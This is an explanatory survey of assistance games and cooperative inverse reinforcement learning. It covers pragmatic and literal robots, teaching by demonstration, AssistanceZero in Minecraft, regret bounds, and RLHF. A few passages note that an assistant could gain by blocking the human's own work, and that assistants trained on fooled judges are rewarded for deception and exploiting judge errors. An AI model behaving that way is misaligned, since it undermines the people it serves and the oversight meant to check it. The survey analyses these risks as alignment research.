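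More planning can even make the outcome worse. Suppose the usual way of doing a task is worth 5 and the robot estimates this correctly. Unusual plans are worth only 2 each, but the robot's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the robot considers ten unusual plans, the highest estimate will average about 4.3, so the robot will probably choose the usual way. If it considers a thousand, the highest estimate will average about 6.9, and the robot will almost certainly choose a plan worth 2.

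In principle, a CIRL robot avoids this problem by averaging over all the rewards that fit the evidence. If its probabilities are right, it allows for how poor its estimates for unusual plans are. But the probabilities may be wrong, and the true reward may not even be among those it considers. For example, a robot might consider only tea and coffee as drinks a person could want, when the person wants water. The person reaches for a glass, which the robot considers five times as likely for a tea drinker as for a coffee drinker. If tea and coffee started out equally likely, the odds are now five to one in favour of tea. If the robot treats a second reach for the glass as independent evidence, the odds become 25 to one.

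Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) note in *Assistance via Empowerment* that inferring a person's goal can fail when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In their example, a robot that can open doors for a person tries to infer the person's goal and mistakenly opens door B. Their alternative tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly the range of outcomes the person can bring about, without inferring a goal. With this method, the robot opens doors B and C but leaves A closed because it is too small for the person, and D closed because it leads to the same place as C.

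The door example illustrates the risk of acting on an inferred goal, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen or that copying is safer. The claim that a copied policy stays closer to what the expert does rests mostly on argument. It also holds only in situations the training data cover, since a cloned policy can drift off the road and DAgger can select a policy that drives over a cliff. In the Minecraft game, where the possible goals were houses and the assistant had practised on many of them, inferring the goal worked better than imitation.

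CIRL also assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) points out that standard preference inference can fail when people are still finding out what they want. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the assumption that people know θ is false and can do serious harm. According to the post, people have clear preferences only within partial models of the world that work in ordinary situations, and their true reward has to be constructed from those preferences. A person's answer about an unfamiliar situation may therefore be little more than a guess. If the robot treats the answer as a report of a known θ, it may become too certain to ask again, even after the person has had time to think.

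## Whether people teach, and whether the robot should assume it

CIRL should help most when the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot and the robot interprets them that way. Researchers call such a human *pedagogic* and such a robot *pragmatic*. The paperclip game showed that ideal players can have a reason to behave this way, but real people may not do so. If they don't, a robot that assumes it is being taught can infer things from their actions that they did not mean to convey.

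### Four levels of reasoning

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches a person take a walk and has to work out whether it may go on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. Suppose the two routes are equally good for the person, and the robot starts out thinking that a ban on the grass is as likely as not. Human and robot can then reason at four levels:

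1. The *literal human* acts as if alone. If there is no ban, this person walks on the grass half the time and on the pavement half the time. If there is a ban, they always take the pavement.
2. The *literal robot* assumes that the human is literal. If the person walks on the grass, the robot knows there is no ban. The pavement is twice as likely under a ban as without one, so seeing the person there raises the robot's belief in a ban from 1/2 to 2/3.
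3. The *pedagogic human* anticipates the literal robot. If there is no ban, this person always walks on the grass, because that settles the question.
4. The *pragmatic robot* anticipates the pedagogic human. If the person takes the pavement, the robot infers that they would have used the grass if they could, and becomes certain of a ban.

The levels could continue with a human who anticipates the pragmatic robot, but in this example there is no doubt left to remove.

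### Soup or salad

In general the hierarchy has no natural end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, avoid climbing it by looking for a human policy and a robot interpretation that fit each other. In their model, the probability that the human chooses an action is proportional to

exp(βQ).

Here Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, including the action's effect on the robot's beliefs. β measures how reliably the human picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high values it is nearly always the best one. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the interpretation depends on Q. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step, finding values that are consistent with each other at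 every step.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that the goal is salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, while soup needs the tomatoes puréed and no spinach. Only the robot can purée or toast, so the person can't finish the soup alone. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot doesn't infer from this that the person wants soup, because it assumes that people act as if the robot already knew the recipe. A pragmatic robot sees the same wait, infers that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and switches to soup. That inference would be wrong if the person wanted salad and had only stopped to answer the phone.

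With four possible recipes, the simulated teams cooked the right dish in the following shares of runs.

| Human's reliability | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfect | 71% | 100% |

In every cell of the table, the human behaves as the robot expects. The table therefore shows how much a well-matched team gains from teaching, but not how a pragmatic robot performs when its partner isn't teaching.

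### People who are asked to teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when they teach. In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, while the other half had to show it to a partner and received a bonus that depended on how well the partner did. For two of the goals, one route revealed the goal earlier than the other, because someone heading elsewhere was less likely to take it. The people who were teaching chose that route in an average of 1.8 of the three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the others. The teachers also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the researchers' model had not predicted.

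The second experiment, with another 60 people, used a task with more to teach. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. People who were teaching made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and sometimes walked in loops where two safe colours met. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are just doing the task, learned the rewards more accurately from the teachers.

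These results show that people can teach by demonstration and that a literal learner benefits, but not how often people teach unprompted, since participants were told to teach and were offered a bonus for it. Participants also believed they were teaching another person, and might treat a robot differently.

Malik and colleagues had twelve people each cook with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Each task had three ingredients, two steps and between two and five possible recipes. Across all tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The pragmatic robot was clearly better only with five recipes, where a wrong guess was easiest to make. Ten participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

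Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. Each participant did the five-recipe task once with each robot, so the main result rests on 12 attempts per robot. The researchers also told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not, which may have influenced the ratings. Many participants nevertheless said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. This is some evidence that people teach even when the robot doesn't expect it, but ten of the twelve participants had a technical background.

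### Which wrong assumption costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach can make two mistakes. The robot can take ordinary behaviour for teaching, or take teaching for ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan prove that the team does at least as well in the second case as in the first, in any game where human and robot share the same reward. If U(H, R) is the expected reward of human H with robot R, then

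U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for the pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human. The literal robot is the best partner for the literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that human. The inequalities hold as long as the human's teaching is no worse than not teaching, even if it isn't perfect.

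Suppose the robot in the park has a parcel to deliver. The right route is the grass if there is no ban and the pavement if there is one. Taking the right route is worth 10, taking the wrong one is worth 0, and asking first and then taking the right one is worth 7. If the person walked on the grass, both robots do the same. If the person took the pavement, the literal robot is only two-thirds sure of a ban, so it expects 6.7 from the pavement and asks instead. The pragmatic robot takes the pavement without asking.

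| Human | Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | pragmatic | 10 |
| pedagogic | literal | 8.5 |
| literal | literal | 7.75 |
| literal | pragmatic | 7.5 |

The last pairing does worst because a literal human sometimes takes the pavement by chance when there is no ban. The pragmatic robot interprets this as a ban and earns nothing. The literal robot earns 7 in the same situation because it is unsure and asks.

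A designer can't decide which robot to build from the ranking alone, because the two mismatched teams contain different humans and the designer chooses only the robot. In the parcel example, switching from a literal to a pragmatic robot gains 1.5 with each person who teaches and loses 0.25 with each person who doesn't. The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than one person in seven teaches. In a task where false certainty does more harm, that share would have to be higher.

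### The robots and the real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each of the three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions, and the robot had to guess the right one from a person's route. The pragmatic robot used a model from cognitive science in which the human earns extra reward for making a literal observer more confident in the true reward function. The model's settings were the ones that had best matched people's behaviour in earlier work.

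As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with the teachers, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot was more accurate in simulations where the teachers followed the model exactly, so the cause must be how real people differ from the model.

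Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group hardly taught. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, but was still higher than the literal robot's, which hardly changed. The rest of the pragmatic robot's loss with real people must come from differences that nobody has identified.

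Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more realistic model of people, in which each action may be either pedagogic or literal. This model predicted the demonstrations far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model, but the robot's guesses were no more accurate.

They explain how this can happen with an example of nine demonstrations. Three come from people with reward A, who take route 1 twice and route 2 once. Six come from people with reward B, who take route 2 twice and route 3 four times. One model has the frequencies exactly right. Another swaps routes 2 and 3 for the people with reward B, which makes the nine demonstrations only a quarter as probable. Yet the second model gives better guesses about the reward. Only route 2 is ambiguous, and two of its three demonstrations come from people with reward B. Given route 2, B is twice as likely as A under the inaccurate model,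 but only equally likely under the accurate one.

The inaccurate model leads to better inference because its error happens to cancel another one. The robot assumes that A and B are equally common, when B is twice as common in the data. With the right starting probabilities, the accurate model would also make B twice as likely as A. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't show that this is what went wrong with the tiles.

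Simulations by Malik and colleagues also suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than the robot's assumptions. They paired four kinds of simulated human with four robots, each of which expected a different kind. Averaged over the robots, teams cooked the right recipe 94 percent of the time with a perfectly rational pedagogic human and 70 percent with a perfectly rational literal one. When the humans made random errors, the figures were 91 percent with the pedagogic human and 41 percent with the literal one. Averaged over the humans, the robot that expected a literal human who makes errors succeeded 66 percent of the time, and the other three about 76 or 77 percent. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could concentrate on robots that are easy to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

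### A shape the person cannot get

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends the pragmatic robot with a case in which a literal robot leaves the person no way to get what they want. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

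Suppose the person wants the low shape, and b is the robot's prior belief in that goal. A literal human who wants the low shape has to place the block at the side. One who wants the tall shape needs both positions filled, so either is an equally good start. When the person places a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the low shape therefore becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the new belief is one third. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person could place their block on top instead, but then the robot would be certain of the tall shape and complete it with a block at the side. The person gets the tall shape whatever they do, as they would for any b below one third.

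In *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis on the same problem, Lazarski (2026) emphasises that this limit holds however rational the human is, because it comes from the tie between two equally good placements. If the other goal allowed m equally good first moves instead of two, the limit would be mb/(mb + 1 − b). With m = 4 and b = 0.2, the limit is one half.

A pedagogic human can break the tie. The method models a literal robot that usually makes the move it rates higher but occasionally makes the other. At a moderate setting of b = 0.2, this robot follows a side block with another side block 34 percent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 percent of the time. The table shows what the person can expect given these rates.

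| Person's goal | Starts at the side | Starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because that makes the robot less likely to get the next block wrong. A perfectly rational pedagogic human therefore starts at the side only for the low shape. A pragmatic robot that models this behavior becomes certain of the goal after one block, whatever its prior belief, and completes the right shape.

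One round of reasoning is enough here. The human responds to the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot responds to that human. The resulting pair is optimal because no team can do better than one whose robot knows the goal from the start, and this team does equally well.

The theorem has three conditions. First, every goal needs its own signalling actions, which aren't the best choice for any other goal, so two possible placements can't separate three shapes. Second, signalling must not reduce the human's reward. This game meets that condition because the tall shape needs a block in both places anyway, but the paperclip game doesn't, because the human there gives up 0.02 in reward to inform the robot. Third, the human must be almost perfectly rational. With b = 0.2 and the setting above, the formulas imply that a pragmatic robot who sees a side block believes in the low shape with a probability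 of about 95 percent if the human's β is 10, 71 percent if it is 5, and 31 percent if it is 1. In the last case, the robot still builds the wrong shape.

The code also depends on the imagined literal robot making errors. If that robot never made the move it rated lower, then at b = 0.2 both starts would earn the same for each goal, and the person would have no reason to signal. The paper checks its results by computation for a range of prior beliefs and reliability settings, with no human participants.

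In reply to Milli and Dragan, the paper argues that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control over the outcome even if its model of the person is wrong. This compares robots by what the person can bring about instead of by average accuracy. Suppose one person in five wants the low shape. With literal people, the pragmatic robot averages 1.2 points and the literal robot 1.6, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side and the pragmatic robot misunderstands them. With pedagogic people, the pragmatic robot averages 2 and the literal robot still averages 1.6. The pragmatic robot therefore earns a higher average reward only if more than half the people teach.

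However, the averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. With the literal robot, everyone who wants the low shape fails every time. With the pragmatic robot, the people who fail could have succeeded by starting on top, and may do so next time. The argument for the pragmatic robot is strongest where people use the same robot repeatedly and can see how it interprets their actions, and weaker where a single misunderstanding does serious harm.

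### Learning from a partner who isn't teaching

A robot can also get better evidence by changing the situation in which the person acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that announces its policy at the start of each round, before the person chooses how to respond. In the main example, the two move a cart through a maze of 49 cells to collect three rewards. Only the person knows where the rewards are, and only the robot can open doors, two at a time. By opening different doors, the robot changes which routes the person can take. Going left reveals more about where the rewards are if the person could also have gone right.

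Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the robot had complete control over how the person's actions change the state, some choice of those effects would make a perfectly rational person's response reveal the whole reward function, except for its scale and a constant. The robot would need to know the reward function already to find that choice, but it could use the result to check a guess in a single round.

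To account for people's mistakes, the robot estimates the reward and the person's reliability, β, together. In simulations, the robot learned much more from watching its partner in new mazes than from watching repeatedly in the same maze.

Mistakes also change how the robot should help. Suppose a person can walk to a prize worth 3 or to a side room where the robot can open a box worth 1. If the robot announces that it will open the box, a person with β = 1 goes to the prize 88 percent of the time, and the average reward is 2.76. If it announces that the box will stay shut, the person goes to the prize 95 percent of the time, and the average rises to 2.86. But if the person is already in the side room, opening the box is better. With an error-prone partner, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point, which makes planning harder. Kleine Büning and colleagues' approximate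 method still did better than one that ignored the partner's errors, and its advantage was greatest when the partner made the most errors. These partners were all simulated too, and they knew the robot's policy in advance, which a real user might not.

### What to measure with real users

The most basic thing to measure is how often people teach without being asked. An experimenter could have the same people do a task alone and then beside a robot, without telling them that it learns, and record how much reward they give up to make their goal clearer. The experimenter could then compare the share of people who teach with thresholds like the one in seven for the parcel and the one in two for the blocks.

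Participants would also have to work with the robots live. Milli and Dragan's robots interpreted routes that participants had recorded for a human learner, so participants could not notice a misunderstanding and adapt. In a live study, each person would use a literal and a pragmatic robot for many rounds, in random order and without labels such as "student". The experimenter would record the total reward, including penalties for questions and detours, because a robot can guess the wrong reward and still do the right thing. Counting the rounds a person needs to correct a misunderstanding would test the claim that pragmatic robots give people more control. Results for each person matter as well as the average, because a robot may work well for most people but consistently misinterpret a few.

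Some of the tasks should have more goals than signals, and in others teaching should take time or effort, because the one-round guarantee doesn't cover either kind. The study would also need many more participants. Detecting an increase in success from 80 to 90 percent by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 independent attempts with each robot, compared with the 12 in Malik and colleagues' five-recipe task.

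## Whether the cooperative game can be solved

Researchers have compared literal and pragmatic robots in games with only a handful of recipes or shapes, largely because bigger assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator that could find the best pair of policies by solving a POMDP, but the coordinator has a huge number of options at every step.

### A rule that covers every goal

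At each step, the coordinator picks a robot action and a rule that gives one human action for every possible θ. With five human actions and ten values of θ, the number of rules is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| = 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

If the robot also has five actions, the coordinator has about 49 million options per step. Adding an eleventh possible goal multiplies that by five.

The number of plans grows even faster over several steps. Standard exact methods for POMDPs compare *conditional plans*. Each consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each possible next observation. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or wait. With two recipes, the coordinator can pair any of 9 rules with any of 3 robot actions, which gives 27 options. A two-step plan needs one option now and another for each of the human's three possible actions, which makes 27⁴ = 531,441 plans.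 With three recipes, there are about 43 million. A program can discard plans that are never the best, but it has to generate them first.

### Working out the human's reply

Malik and colleagues avoid searching through the rules by planning backwards from the last step. When their method evaluates a plan for the robot, it already has the robot's response to each human action. The human knows θ and can see everything else that matters, so for any given θ, the program can calculate where each human action would lead and pick the best one. With five actions and ten values of θ, this takes 50 calculations and finds the best of the 9.8 million rules for that robot plan.

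For example, suppose the robot plans to make soup if the person adds tomatoes and a sandwich if they wait. For a person who wants soup, adding tomatoes is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. For a person who wants a sandwich, the values are reversed. The program chooses the person's action for each recipe separately, so the person adds tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. The optimal pair used the same signals in one of Malik and colleagues' games.

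The program can treat the recipes separately because the plan has already fixed the robot's responses. A sandwich lover's behavior affects what the robot should infer from the tomatoes, but not what a soup lover gains by adding them. The program accounts for the robot's uncertainty later, when it averages each plan's value over the robot's belief about θ and chooses the plan with the highest average.

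In symbols, let σ be a robot plan that starts with the action aᴿ, and let σ(aᴴ) be the plan the robot follows after seeing the human take action aᴴ. The value of σ in state s, for a human with reward parameter θ, is

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(σ(aᴴ), s′, θ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Calculating a state's value from the values of the states that follow it is called a Bellman update. Malik and colleagues prove that their modified version still finds an optimal pair and reduces the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

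The method also works for people who make mistakes. The program replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by probability. The probabilities can follow any formula based on the actions' values, such as the exp(βQ) rule, but the designer has to know which formula fits the person.

Malik and colleagues timed the exact method with both updates on the cooking game with two ingredients.

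| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. When the researchers added a third ingredient, the standard method had no solution after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. They also built the update into approximate methods, which sample possible futures instead of listing them all. This let them solve games with up to seven ingredients, including one game with about 10¹⁰ states. In another test, a scientist and a Mars rover took turns to collect four rocks on a grid of 25 squares. With turns of two moves each, the new method found a policy within two hours, while the other methods ran out of memory.

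The cooking game's ten billion states come from the possible quantities of each ingredient, but the robot has only a few recipes to tell apart. The program has to go through every value of θ, which is impossible if θ describes a building or a piece of software. The number of robot plans still grows very quickly with the length of the task.

### More than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses

In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, θ is the blueprint of a house. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

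Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the human's policy before training the assistant. The assistant then only has to solve an ordinary POMDP, as in Fern and colleagues' model. A solution is the best response to that human policy, but the two policies together may not be optimal.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The resulting assistant was no help. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong and lose reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also includes the human's blocks, which makes the effect of the assistant's actions hard to detect. A version that helped slightly rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, among other changes, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an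 assistance game. Such an assistant could gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero's network therefore has two extra outputs. From the history of the game so far, it produces:

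- probabilities for the assistant's next action
- an estimate of the total future reward
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the finished house
- probabilities for the human's next action.

The third output replaces a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals with 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block, which depends only on what belongs in that position. Suppose a position has a 70 percent chance of being stone and a 30 percent chance of being empty. Placing a stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the chance of stone were 40 percent, the average would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until the human had built more.

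To choose an action, the program searches as follows:

1. Pick an assistant action that has a high estimated value or that the search has rarely tried, with a preference for actions the network rates as promising.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out the new state of the grid and calculate the expected reward from the predicted house.
4. Repeat these steps until the search reaches a history it hasn't visited before, and use the network to estimate the future reward from there.
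5. Update the estimated value of every assistant action along the way.

During training, the program does this 100 times to choose each action, favouring the actions it tried most often. It plays many games at once with the simulated human and trains the network on the results. The network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the blueprint and the human's actions. The training program can use the blueprint as a label because it chose the house, but the assistant has to act without seeing it.

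The network tended to adapt too much to the latest houses, so training also penalises large changes in its predictions about a game. In a separate test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with this penalty and 18 percent without it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses kept out of training, with a human model based on imitation learning. The human's actions in the table are the blocks this model placed or broke.

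| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, AssistanceZero did just as well when it skipped the search and chose actions directly from its network. The search is therefore useful mainly for training the network.

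### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant that is the best response to a simulated human may be a poor partner for a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior with recordings of five people building houses in 18 games. The people worked alone half the time and with an experienced player's help the other half. The table shows four of the models and their log loss, which measures how badly a model predicts what the people did, so lower is better.

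| Human model | Log loss | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| cloning with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The first two models learned to build by maximising reward, and they build far faster than people. The cloned model predicts individual actions best but builds too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues think it suffers from compounding error, so the problem that led to DAgger also affects the simulated human in an assistance game. The fourth model, piKL, searches for rewarding actions while staying close to the cloned policy. It predicts people's actions almost as well as the cloned model and builds at nearly human speed.

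Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising human models did worst when paired with the other models, while training with piKL generally produced the best assistants. A piKL human needed 245 actions alone, 179 with the final assistant, and 241 with an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert helper.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice attempt, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero's assistant and once with an expert human, in an order that varied between participants. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the gap between AssistanceZero and the expert as sizeable, although the confidence intervals for those two ratings almost overlap.

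The game avoids several difficulties that an everyday assistant would face. Participants saw the blueprint as a transparent outline in the game, so they knew θ, and it never changed. The reward for each block was exact. The piKL human plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never chooses actions to teach the assistant. The training also discounts later rewards by 5 percent per step, so a block placed 50 steps later counts for only about 8 percent of its full value. This gives the assistant little incentive to take actions that help only many steps later.

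### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero works well in practice but offers no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible pair of policies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives such a guarantee for a much simpler game, repeated over K rounds. In each round, the human observes the current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees this action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. θ can change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins.

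In a small example, a canteen robot offers 20 lunches to a customer who has ten possible moods but only three unlabelled buttons. Each lunch suits some of the moods, and serving it earns 1 if it suits the customer's current mood and 0 if it doesn't. The customer's policy assigns a button to each mood and the robot's policy assigns a lunch to each button, so there are 3¹⁰ × 20³, or about 472 million, pairs of policies.

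The search is easier than this suggests, because once the robot has assigned a lunch to each button, the customer can press the best button for each mood. The players only need to find the best three lunches, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three from 20. But with ten buttons and 100 lunches there are about 17 trillion ways, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

A quick method is to pick the lunch that suits the most moods, then the one that suits the most of the remaining moods, and so on. If there are k buttons, then at each step some lunch in the best possible set would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current choices and that set. After k choices, the gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The method thus achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result, and at least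 70 percent with three buttons.

This argument works because each new lunch adds less when the menu is already good, a property called *submodularity*. Assistance games still have this property when the human's actions earn reward themselves. The paper uses a more elaborate algorithm for that case and guarantees the same 63 percent. It defines *assistance regret* as

(1 − 1/e) × (total reward of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (total reward received).

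If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average reward eventually reaches at least 63 percent of the best pair's average, or gets arbitrarily close to that level.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game of this kind unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP contains those that a randomised program can solve quickly with a limited chance of missing a solution. The proof uses the lunch problem, a version of the maximum coverage problem. The lunch problem would be just as hard if a single program controlled both players and knew how common each mood was.

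The result is about the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier. For example, if the customer had a button for every mood, they could reveal their mood immediately. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* relies on separate signals of this kind.

The players also have to agree on a code, since each learns separately. In the paper's solution, the human's learner privately plans for both players and follows the human half of the plan. The assistant's learner tries different responses to each human action and tracks the rewards. Whenever the human's plan changes, the assistant has to relearn its responses, so the plan should change rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly.

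The human's plan changes about √K times. An assistant that has to follow p successive plans has a regret of order √(Kp), so here the regret is of order K^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code for describing plans, the human can communicate each new plan through a series of actions. The assistant then doesn't have to find the plan by trial and error, and the regret falls to order K^(1/2), the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

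After 10,000 rounds, K^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, while K^(1/2) is 100, or 0.01 per round. But the full bounds also depend on the number of actions. For the canteen, the bound without a shared code guarantees nothing until almost two million rounds, even ignoring its logarithmic factor, which is more than 5,000 years at one lunch a day. The paper says the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real learners could be much faster.

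The assistant must also observe the reward after every round, whereas the robot in the original CIRL game never sees it. The assistant sees the reward for the lunch it chose, but not what any other lunch would have earned. This setup suits a service whose users rate every result honestly, but not a robot that can observe only the person's behaviour. The guarantee also requires both the assistant and the human to follow algorithms, and few customers would do so.

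The guarantee also requires the preferences to be fixed in advance. If they can depend on how the players have acted, the players may never learn to cooperate well. With three preferences and two signals, an adversary can keep their average reward at least 1/6 below that of the best fixed pair, however long they play. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone whose tastes change in response to what the robot serves, though such a person would rarely be as difficult as an adversary. It also doesn't cover a long task with one goal, such as building a house, because each round is a single exchange.

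### Assistance games and language models

Assistance games have had little influence on how companies train language models. By 2022 the usual approach was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) notes that learning from preferences is a special case of an assistance game, one in which the human's actions only provide information about the reward. The language model also keeps no explicit probabilities for what a particular user wants.

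RLHF is much easier to apply because it needs only people's judgements of answers. An assistance game needs a simulated person who can react to anything the assistant does, a way to represent every goal that person might have, and a method of planning under uncertainty. More realistic assumptions make the game harder. For example, if people are still finding out what they like, the assistant must also estimate what they believe about their own preferences. Language models also learn a lot about what people want from ordinary text, which leaves less for inverse reinforcement learning to add.

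The simpler method has drawbacks, however. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, people doing RLHF usually compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, so a question that would lead to a better answer two messages later gets little credit. The people judging can also be fooled into preferring an unhelpful answer, which rewards deception.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how an assistance game for language models might work. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the description, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. Some tests could be hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs that the user hadn't noticed.

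If the judge checked the result against the description, an assistant would gain nothing by misleading the simulated user. It could still gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes, so some incentive to deceive would remain. A short description also leaves out much of what a real user cares about.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to conversation. In its version of the game, the user has a hidden intent, and the reward is the value of the final result minus a penalty for the messages needed to reach it. Like Shah's household robot, the assistant should ask a question only when the answer is likely to be worth more than the interruption. As in AssistanceZero, the user's policy is fixed. A language model plays the user, given a true or supposed intent.

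Other researchers are developing similar components for ordinary multi-turn reinforcement learning. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an assistant in conversations with a fixed, learned user simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) gives its simulated user an intent and tries two sources of reward, the simulator itself and a separate judge that scores each reply given the conversation so far. In an assistance game, the score would depend on the user's hidden intent.

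All these methods need a realistic simulated user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that language models trained as assistants are unusually cooperative when they play users. When GPT-4o plays a user with a programming problem, its requests are clear and direct, which makes the assistant's job easier. The reward-maximising builders in Minecraft were unrealistic in a similar way. *Flipping the Dialogue* instead trains a model to play the user, and reports that it behaves more like real users.

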